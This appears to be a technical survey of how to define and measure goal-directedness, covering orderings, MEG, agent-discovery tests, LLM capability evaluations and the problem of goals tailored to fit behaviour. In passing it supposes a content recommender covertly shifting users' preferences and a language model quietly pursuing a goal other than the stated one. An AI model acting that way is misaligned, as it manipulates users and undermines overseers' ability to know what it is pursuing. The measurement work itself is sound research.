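Ergodic systems, in Dovetail's sense, follow paths that eventually spread out over the whole state space, so they never settle in a small target. Many physical laws seem to be ergodic, yet we constantly see what looks like optimization. Dovetail answers that optimization can be a temporary property of a path. Flint's definition has the same problem because any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. He suggests either assuming an external power source or requiring the system to approach its target only up to a time T. With a time limit, a disturbance shortly before T can keep the system from reaching its target in time even if it stays inside its basin, so robustness becomes a separate requirement (own reasoning).

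Another meaning of "ergodic" avoids the conflict. *A Framework for Objective-Driven Dynamical Stochastic Fields* (2025) calls a system ergodic if its long-run average state does not depend on where it started. A ball in a valley with one lowest point meets this condition because it spends nearly all its time at the bottom wherever we drop it (own reasoning).

### Climbing an ordering

A target set divides configurations into those inside it and those outside it. This doesn't suit someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, because they will try to go faster whatever speed they reach. When a commenter raised this case, Flint agreed that his definition can't handle a goal that has a direction but no endpoint. His own example of a person earning money has the same feature, since a bank balance has no upper limit.

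Altair and Dovetail prefer to rank the states and say that a system optimizes when its state moves up the ranking over time. Dovetail points out that this requires only two orderings, one of states and one of moments. The strictest version requires each state the system passes through to rank at least as high as the one before. For example, if two gases mix in a container and we rank states by entropy, the container moves up the ranking.

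Any deterministic system that reaches an attractor in finitely many steps also climbs some ordering of its states. We can rank states by how many steps they are from the attractor, with fewer steps ranking higher, so that each step moves the system up one place (own working). A more obvious ordering may not work. If we rank a ball's positions in a valley by height, with lower positions ranking higher, the ball moves down the ranking when it rolls past the bottom and up the other side, even though friction keeps reducing its total energy.

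The ordering also settles the case in which all outcomes are equally bad. If every state available to the black-hole mouse has the same rank, the mouse cannot move to a higher-ranked state. If we rank the black hole above the grid, the mouse does move to a higher-ranked state, so we need to know the right ranking before we can judge whether the mouse is optimizing. Flint was wary of orderings because one can find an ordering that makes almost any system look like an optimizer. He wanted to keep the requirement that a system resume moving toward its target after someone pushes it off course.

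An ordering tells us whether a system is moving up, but Dovetail grants that comparing the strength of two systems usually requires more information, such as probabilities or utilities. The AI Safety Camp essay that criticized orderings describes difficulties even when nothing is random. If a system has a natural end, we can compare final states. Otherwise, we have to choose a time at which to compare states, decide when a path has converged, or combine the ranks along the way. We can't average ranks without treating them as numbers, so we can use only the highest, lowest, median or a similar position. In the following example, a higher number means only a higher rank (own working).

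| System | Ranks over five steps | Highest | Lowest | Median | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 1, 1, 1 | **9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | **3** | 3 |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | **6** |

System A wins if we use the highest rank, although it reaches a good state only once. Using the lowest rank rewards system B for never getting worse, even though it never improves. System C has the best final state, but only because we stopped after five steps. Requiring every step to improve the state would exclude any system that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain, such as a chess player who sacrifices a piece. We could allow temporary losses by dividing time into longer episodes, but then we would have to choose their length and how to rank them.

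One response to the essay was that we should never combine ranks over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent values having done something, its memory of doing it is part of the later state. This view removes the need for a formula to combine ranks, but it leaves "later" undefined.

Chance makes comparison harder because an ordering usually can't rank two gambles. It can rank them only when one is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level or better (own reasoning).

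The essay considers converting ranks into bits with Yudkowsky's formula, using a reference agent to supply the default probabilities at each step. We could then add up the bits over time, perhaps giving less weight to later steps. But finding the best optimizer would then mean finding the agent with the highest expected total, which is the standard problem of maximizing a reward. The essay takes this as a reason to doubt that orderings are useful for measuring optimization. The objection is weaker if we use orderings only to describe which way a system is moving.

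## Predicting behaviour from a goal

If you know that a friend wants to catch the 8:15 train, you can predict that she will leave home before eight, even if you know nothing about her brain. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, even if we haven't found the goal anywhere inside the system.

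This suggests measuring how strongly a system is directed toward a goal by how much that goal improves our predictions of its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

### From a goal to a prediction

Knowing a clumsy system's goal is little help in predicting its behaviour, since someone aiming for the bullseye may miss by a little or a lot. MEG therefore uses a family of predictions, one for each level of success. The calculation for the mice has four steps.

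1. Draw a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with their probabilities. The cheese's position S affects the mouse's move D, and S and D determine whether the mouse eats, T.
2. Choose a candidate decision and a candidate utility function. Here the decision is D, and the utility is +1 for eating and −1 for going hungry.
3. Work out which expected utilities are attainable, here everything from −1 to 1. For each one, find the most random policy that attains it, meaning the policy that leaves the most uncertainty about D for someone who knows S.
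4. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the mouse does. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform prediction, which gives every action the same probability.

The randomness in step 3 keeps assumptions that the goal doesn't imply out of the prediction. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse could also reach 0.6 by always going to cheese on the left and going to cheese on the right 60% of the time. That policy leaves 0.49 bits of uncertainty about the moves, compared with 0.72 for going to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides (own calculation). The goal gives no reason to expect a difference between left and right, so MEG uses the policy that treats both sides the same.

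For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s])

The number β is the "rationality parameter". At zero the policy is uniform, and as β grows it concentrates on the best action. A negative β favours worse actions. The score is then

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S)] − log(1/n)

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over the system's actual behaviour.

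Setting β = ln 2 predicts the 80% mouse best, and makes the right move four times as likely as the wrong one. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform prediction. The score is the difference, which is 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. For the seeking mouse, an infinite β predicts every move perfectly, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or 1 bit.

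MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence that the system follows a goal-directed policy and not a random one. They suggest estimating it from recorded runs and describe the estimate as unbiased, but it is too high on average if β is fitted to the same runs. After a single run, even the random mouse scores 1 bit, because setting β to infinity if the mouse ate, or to minus infinity if it didn't, fits the run perfectly. After two runs, its score averages half a bit (own calculation), and the error shrinks further with more runs.

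The table gives the scores in bits for all the mice, with eating as the goal. In this table, the black-hole mouse always sets off toward the cheese. The MEG scores are this report's own calculations, except those for the 80% and seeking mice.

| Case | MEG | I(S; D) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking mouse | 1 | 1 |
| Avoiding mouse | 1 | 1 |
| Random mouse | 0 | 0 |
| 80% mouse | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Fixed-cheese mouse | 1 | 0 |
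| Black-hole mouse | 0 | 1 |

MEG equals the mutual information between situation and action, I(S; D), for every mouse with reachable cheese on either side. Both measures subtract the uncertainty about the move that remains once we know where the cheese is. I(S; D) subtracts it from the entropy of the mouse's actual moves, and MEG subtracts it from the entropy of a uniform choice. Both entropies are 1 bit if the mouse goes left as often as right.

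The fixed-cheese mouse always goes right, so its moves have no entropy and carry no information. But the goal of eating predicts every move, while a uniform prediction gives each one a probability of one half. The black-hole mouse's moves carry a full bit of information about the cheese but don't affect its utility, so the goal yields only the uniform prediction and MEG is zero.

A system can be predictable and still score zero. If the cheese may be on either side, a clockwork toy that always turns left has an expected utility of 0, the same as a random mouse. Anyone who has watched the toy can predict its moves, but knowing the goal doesn't help them do it.

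More generally, the best-fitting policy has the same expected utility as the actual one. For a single decision, this expected utility is the only feature of the system's policy that affects the score (own working). The lopsided mouse that always gets the left cheese and gets 60% of the right cheese therefore scores 0.28 bits, like the 80% mouse. Garrabrant's measure gives the same figures with its arguments reversed. So although MEG starts from prediction, with a known utility function it measures how far performance is from chance.

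### Sign, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties. The first is that MEG stays the same if we add a constant to the utilities or multiply them by any number except zero. This holds because they fit β separately for each utility function. An existing technique from inverse reinforcement learning leaves β at 1, so its predictions depend on the scale of the utilities. For the seeking mouse, the average log probability is then −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with ±2, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same.

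The multiplier may be negative, which turns the best outcome into the worst, so the avoiding mouse scores as high as the seeking mouse. MacDermott and colleagues accept this for simplicity, but they also suggest making the score negative whenever the system's expected utility is below that of a uniformly random policy. The avoiding mouse then scores −1 bit.

The repair uses random behaviour as a default, so it fails when random behaviour does unusually well. For example, Filan's Go player gets a negative score because Shin Jinseo would take over if the player moved at random (own working).

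Second, the score is never below zero or above the sum of log n over all the decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only best or only worst policy. Suppose a mouse has four exits and two lead to cheese. If it always takes the same one of those two, it scores 1 bit out of a possible 2, because the goal doesn't predict which of the two it will choose (own calculation).

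A system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. This is the desired result when every available outcome is equally bad, although the score still jumps if a slight preference becomes exact indifference.

### Unknown goals

Sometimes we suspect that a system has a goal but don't know what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change users' preferences in an unknown direction. In such cases they calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest score. If the target is whether a mouse eats, the mouse can only prefer eating, prefer going hungry, or be indifferent.

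If a system follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction. The taxi that always takes passengers to the airport, station or harbour they ask for scores zero if the target is only the destination, because it visits all three equally often. If the target also includes the request, the taxi scores 1.58 bits. The contrary taxi, which follows a fixed rule for going somewhere other than requested, gets the same score because some utility function rewards exactly that rule. Knowing the goal helps to expose a system that works against it. If we specify the goal as going where the passenger asks, the contrary taxi's signed score is −0.58 bits (own calculation).

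The paper also proves that if a decision affects next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, the system must be at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's outcome. This is because we can turn any utility function over next week's outcome into one over tomorrow's state by giving each state the average utility it leads to. We therefore don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. However, a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is the system's final goal.

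### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one extra square upward. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility version of MEG, a small neural network represented the candidate utility functions, and the algorithm adjusted the network to predict the agent's moves as well as possible.

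In one experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the unknown-utility score fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both were close to zero from ε = 0.7 onward. The two scores probably differ so much at ε = 0.1 because of the cliff. A few random steps beside it lose a lot of reward, so the agent did badly by the true reward even though most of its moves followed a clear pattern.

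The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, apart from a small rise at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the agent looked strongly directed toward a narrower goal than the one it had.

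With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the score for the true reward, even though a search over all utility functions should score at least as high as any one of them. The algorithm can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its results are only lower bounds.

These small tests of optimal or deliberately weakened policies show that the algorithms behave roughly as intended, but not how MEG would perform on a large system with an unknown goal. Computing MEG requires running alternative policies in the environment, which may be intractable for large problems, according to the paper.

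### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy works equally well and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

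Rajcic and Søgaard use the case without cheese to argue that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every behaviour in that case a score of zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid. On their reading, all behaviours are equally directed toward the cheese, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the mouse lacks the goal.

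The permissiveness objection fails. A score of zero always means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. The random mouse also scores zero when there is cheese to find. A mouse without cheese would be hard to classify only if we divided by the highest attainable score, because the result would be 0/0 (own reasoning).

But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can't tell what the mouse wants from a score of zero. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid scores the same as one that falls asleep. Like Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, the searching mouse seems to have a goal it can't reach in its surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues themselves caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. We could tell the two mice apart by putting cheese in the grid and watching what they do.

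The stone's MEG score depends on which actions we list. If staying put is its only action, the upper bound is log 1, so the score is zero. If we also list left and right, the stone still always stays, so it never gets the cheese. Its signed score for cheese is then −0.58 bits, as if it avoided cheese, and its score for staying put is the maximum, 1.58 bits (own calculation). MEG therefore excludes the stone only if we already know that it can't move.

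In the black hole example, Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we could describe the mouse's two moves as leading to different states with the same utility. The score stays at zero as long as the utility is the same. But if the target records which side the mouse entered from, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 1 bit for entering from the left (own calculation). These results are consistent because falling into the hole and entering it from the left are different targets. An unknown-utility score therefore has little meaning without the list of variables used to compute it.

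Rajcic and Søgaard describe Dennett's view as reserving talk of goals for systems too complex to explain by their physics or design. MEG omits this condition because it compares the goal only with a uniform guess. For example, suppose we treat "roll left" and "roll right" as the two actions of a ball in a valley. The goal of reaching the bottom predicts the ball's movement perfectly, so the ball scores 1 bit (own calculation), even though we can predict its movement just as well from its weight and the slope.

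### Which cheese, and whose plan

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can distinguish a goal consisting of n conditions from one that adds another condition, unless we have precise definitions of both. A mouse that goes for cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. Winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time are different goals, but a player who always wins quickly achieves both.

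In CliffWorld, for example, the agent's reward covered up to four squares, but its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better. An experimenter can test two goals that predict different behaviour by moving the cheese or offering another kind. But no behavioural measure can separate goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation the system will meet. The difference between such goals may not matter to people who care only about predictions, but it does matter to anyone who plans to put the system somewhere new.

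The way goals combine also affects the behaviour they predict. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat whose goal in one situation is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and in another is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Combining the two resulting behaviours differs from combining the goals and then acting rationally to reach all three cheeses. Two descriptions that mention the same cheeses can therefore predict different behaviour, and when they do, we can test which one fits.

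Rajcic and Søgaard's last objection concerns multiple agents. If two mice smell the same cheese, observe each other and move at the same moment, each decision depends on the other. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and its probabilities no longer break down into one factor per variable. Methods from game theory can handle some loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other also has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

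Dividing the chase into short time steps removes the loop, because a mouse can't respond to a move that the other is making at the same instant. We can then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, but this gives misleading results if the second mouse would change its strategy in response to the alternative policies used to calculate MEG (own reasoning).

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system alone. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of several agents. Much of their conclusion is compatible with MEG, since Dennett's idea already ties goals to their usefulness for prediction and the MEG paper says that its scores depend heavily on the choice of variables. But anyone who calculates a score from the same variables, environment and policy gets the same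 number.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This separates agents from things that do the right thing by accident. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly. The rock blocks the water as well as any plug, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. In contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would probably choose new ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

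In the paper's own example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It has a 0.75 probability of reaching the square it chooses and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right yields cheese 70% of the time and going left 30% (own calculation), so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the opposite side, it should go left. If the cheese is also moved to the left most of the time, it should go right again. A mouse that learns of these changes over repeated trials and adjusts its choice is an agent.

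To formalize this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable* that sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The ice and the mouse's decision rule each have one. Their algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records which ones respond. The algorithm can also identify what the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

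They prove that the method correctly identifies decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which a real mouse is unlikely to do. Another is that different agents have separate utilities. When a human and a robot share a utility function, the algorithm merges them into one agent.

This test settles some cases that MEG leaves open (own reasoning). The fixed-cheese animal would adapt if stepping right started to move it left, but the clockwork toy would not. The ball doesn't adapt either. The black-hole mouse may count as an agent, because we can remove the black hole and see whether the mouse learns to reach the cheese. The avoiding mouse is also an agent, and we can infer its goal from how it adapts, since it finds a new way to avoid the cheese after each change.

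A drawback of this test is that a thermostat fails it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues reply that its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program generally doesn't. By that reasoning, a bottle cap and its designers also form an agent (own reasoning). This seems right as a claim about the designers, but it doesn't explain why people say that a thermostat controls the temperature and hesitate to say that a bottle cap controls anything.

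MacDermott and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, object that the test gives a yes or no instead of a degree, and that it depends on which variables we label as mechanisms. The same causal model can yield an agent with the labels and none without them. They concede that the test has an advantage over MEG, which describes behaviour only in the situations a system meets. Two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different MEG scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after interventions might fix this, but leave it for future work.

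### Allowing for capability

The 80% mouse may have a perfect nose and care only moderately about cheese. Or it may do its best with a nose that is right 80% of the time. MEG gives it 0.28 bits in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

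GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return for this capability − random return)

"Return" means the total reward, averaged over runs. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. If eating gives a reward of 1 and going hungry gives 0, the 80% mouse scores 0.6 with a perfect nose and 1 with the weak one. A mouse that smells the cheese perfectly but always avoids it scores −1 (own calculation).

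The formula doesn't resolve the stone or black-hole case, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory deal with both because it limits the best possible behaviour to what the system can do. In the black-hole case, all three returns are equal, so the score is 0/0. If we compare the stone with something that moves left, moves right or stays at random, the random return is one third, and both the stone's actual return and its best possible return are zero. The score is then 1, which makes the stone fully directed toward cheese it can never reach (own calculation).

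To apply the measure to language models, Everitt and colleagues had to estimate what each model was capable of. They used a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading contained random error of about 10%. There were four main tasks:

- *Information Gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks.
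- *Cognitive Effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- *Plan and Execute*: also build those towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts.
- *Combined*: do the same without being told the heights.

They then tested the parts of each task separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. A simulation added errors of the same size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. This gave the tower the model should have managed if it had measured as carefully within the larger task as it did when only measuring.

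They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower.

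The scores differed from raw performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but the two leading models scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. The two GPT-4 models scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a tower on request but no better than the others at the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. Encouragement in the prompt improved performance, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

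Conversation length alone doesn't explain the shortfall, even if models get worse as a conversation grows longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the whole task.

The measure relies on the assumption that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. A model that made only half an effort on both would look less capable than it is and could still score 1 (own reasoning). The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which competes with measuring a block many times. A model could therefore score low on the stated goal while strongly pursuing another.

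*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model's internal states as well as its behaviour. It compares the model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, while varying the grid's size, obstacle density and goal structure. Performance depended on the difficulty of the task and remained stable under changes that didn't affect difficulty. The researchers then used *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal states, to recover a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's actions broadly agreed with this map.

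Such a map could help interpret agents that are mistaken about their situation. If an agent walks to the wrong square because its map puts the goal there, its behaviour looks poorly directed at the real goal. Comparing its moves with its map would show that it was heading for where it believed the goal was. This depends on reading the map reliably. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, but could not use probes on the raw weights to identify which task a network had learned. Identifying a task from weights is harder than reading internal states while a system runs, so the two results don't conflict.

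Even a perfect reading of a system's internal states might not determine its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its internal states would show where it expects to find yellow things, but whether we should say it wants cheese would still depend on what its surroundings contain.

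## Goals that fit any behaviour

If we may choose a system's goal freely, we can find one that fits anything it does. Someone who wants to show that a rock optimizes can argue as follows:

1. A system optimizes if its behaviour maximizes some utility function.
2. Any assignment of numbers to possible histories of the world is a utility function.
3. For any behaviour, we can assign 1 to the history in which the system does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history.
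4. The behaviour maximizes this function, because no history has a value above 1.

By this argument, every system optimizes. The rock, for example, has the goal of staying in its field unless someone kicks it. Steps 3 and 4 are clearly true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that every assignment of numbers is an acceptable goal, or that maximizing a utility function is enough for optimization. Dovetail doesn't consider the argument a serious challenge, but holds that a good definition has to clarify it.

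McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a stronger version. Suppose an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer may ascribe to the system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. The goal is an event whose probability the system tries to maximize, and the beliefs may be false. For every deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. For example, the observer can say the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make the goal impossible to achieve.

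Less contrived beliefs can similarly make a goal fit a behaviour. A clockwork toy that always turns left can be described as wanting cheese and believing that the cheese is always on the left. The mouse that avoids cheese can be described as wanting it and believing that its own legs work in reverse (own examples).

The random mouse is an exception, because no goal makes flipping a coin the only best behaviour. If going left is more likely to succeed than going right, always going left beats the coin, and if both are equally likely to succeed, it does just as well. But flipping a coin can be the only best behaviour if the system has no memory. Suppose a driver must leave the road at the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed the first. He fails if he always leaves or never leaves. If he flips a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, and any other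 odds do worse (own calculation, based on a standard puzzle that McGregor and colleagues discuss).

Requiring the supposed beliefs to change sensibly as information arrives doesn't help. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a behaviour is optimal for one combination of goal and beliefs, it remains optimal for an updated version of that combination. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not succeeded yet, because its actions would make no difference if it had.

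Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also consider the system's internal state. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system sees only part of the state of its surroundings.) They require the internal state to encode beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and the system's actions to be optimal given those beliefs and a goal. The rock can pass even this test if we describe it as having one internal state, which encodes an unchanging belief that it is in a world where lying still is best (own reasoning).

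### A goal that fits every behaviour

A constant utility function gives every history the same number, so every behaviour maximizes it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which found that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any system whose outputs we regard as decisions. Under step 1, the seeking, avoiding and random mice would therefore all optimize for the same thing.

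We can exclude constant functions, which predict nothing, by requiring that some other available behaviour would have done worse. This requirement also excludes the black-hole mouse if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. But it doesn't exclude the function in step 3, under which nearly every other behaviour does worse. That function predicts every detail of the system's behaviour, but we can't write it down until we know what the system did.

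### Which definitions are exposed

The argument is a problem for any definition that lets us choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem if we fix the ordering beforehand. But if we shuffle a pack of 52 cards and then rank the resulting order above all others, the shuffle scores 225.6 bits. Similarly, the random mouse scores 1 bit on every run if we wait to see whether it eats or goes hungry and then rank that outcome higher (own calculation).

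The version of MEG for unknown goals can fit a goal to any behaviour if the candidate utility functions include ones tailored to that behaviour. Definitions based on climbing an ordering have the same problem if the ordering isn't fixed in advance. Flint's definition doesn't fix the target either, and it excludes the rock only by requiring the target to be smaller than the basin.

Entropy reduction and the mutual information between situation and action are defined without a goal, so nobody can tailor a goal to fit the behaviour, although someone could still choose the variables to get a high score. Measures that use a utility function avoid this problem if someone states the function beforehand. The test by Kenton and colleagues is also less vulnerable to it, because the test depends on how a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

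### Fixing the goal in advance

If someone names an order of the cards before the shuffle, the chance of a match is 1 in 2^225.6. Stating the goal first therefore stops a shuffle from getting credit for whatever order it happens to produce. It doesn't exclude the rock, since anyone can name the goal of lying in the same field tomorrow, and the rock will achieve it. To exclude the rock, we also need a default in which it might have ended up elsewhere, or a requirement that the outcome depend on what the system does.

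Fixing the goal in advance is also little help to a biologist who doesn't know what an unfamiliar animal wants. The biologist could guess the goal from the first ten runs and score only the later ones. A goal tailored to one shuffle would fail on the next, but the rock's goal would pass every time (own reasoning).

Another compromise is to write a list of goals beforehand and choose one from it after seeing the outcome. With N goals on the list, a high score can arise by chance in up to N ways, so we subtract log₂ N bits from the score. If the list contains 1,024 orders of the cards and the shuffle matches one of them, its score falls from 225.6 to 215.6 bits (own calculation).

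### Penalizing complicated goals

If the list of goals is endless, we can subtract a different amount from each goal's score, such as the length in bits of the goal's shortest description in some fixed language. Nearly every order of 52 cards takes about 226 bits to describe, which cancels the shuffle's score. A sorted pack is just as improbable, but "by suit, then by rank" might take only 50 bits to describe, so sorting the pack still scores about 176 bits. If no description is the beginning of another, the chance that a random process scores at least b bits on at least one goal is at most 2^(−b) (own working).

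Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a related penalty in work that MacDermott and colleagues consider the closest to their own. They compare two kinds of description of the same system. A *device* description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* description consists of a goal and a fixed chance of taking the best action for it at each step. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

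P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over goals using their prior weights. M_d is the corresponding average over devices.

The goal of reaching the ground does not explain the shape of a falling stone's path, but Newton's laws predict it. A thermostat's rule, "heat when it is cold", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights.

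Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on paths through a small grid with four coloured balloons. They described each path as the work of either an agent whose goal was to reach one of the balloons or a device whose next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. The table shows how surprising each path was under each kind of description, measured as −ln of its probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

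| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | **18.0** | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | **11.3** |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | **72.0** |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | **20.1** | 45.6 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | **30.3** |
| 100 random moves | **141.6** | 144.1 |

The agent description fitted the path that changes direction better than the device description only when the prior let agents switch goals. Without that prior, the agent figure was 92.1. The random path shows a limitation of having only two categories. Both descriptions fit it worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which gives 138.6 (own calculation), yet the formula gives "device" a probability of 92%.

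These tests don't show whether the penalty works against tailored goals, because the list contained only four goals. It also left out avoiding walls, a goal that Orseau and colleagues admit one might be tempted to attribute to the system that turns at walls.

The general version allows every computable device and goal, and gives a description of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ). But we can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a fixed program that works out the best actions for a given goal. The device description is therefore never much longer, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description over the device description.

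One remedy is to penalize devices for computing time as well. This shifts the advantage to agents, whose planning time is not penalized, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by weighting each goal by 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. Suppose a behaviour takes 100 bits to describe directly. A 10-bit goal that explains it gets a penalty of 20 bits, so it is preferred to the direct description. A goal that spells out the behaviour itself takes 100 bits and gets a penalty of 200, so the direct description is preferred (own example).

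Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents using learning theory, has proposed comparing the complexity of a goal with the complexity of pursuing it. By her definition, a policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and beliefs, every policy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the goal and beliefs together. Complexity includes both program length and computing time. A goal that spells out the policy is about as complex as the policy itself, so it gives a g close to zero.

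The rock scores close to zero, but so does the seeking mouse, because "go toward the cheese" is hardly more complex than the goal of eating it (own reasoning). The proposal therefore measures how hard a goal is to pursue rather than whether the system pursues it. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* raises the related concern that a later measure of Kosoy's might give some very agentic programs low scores, because algorithms that explicitly search for the best action can be simple.

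### Separating goals from planning

Orseau and colleagues allow agents to make mistakes, but only random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for mistakes of any kind, because people make systematic ones. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents the goal, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For the avoiding mouse, compatible pairs include the following (own example):

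- The mouse dislikes cheese and plans well.
- It likes cheese and always chooses the worst action.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces the same moves for any reward function.
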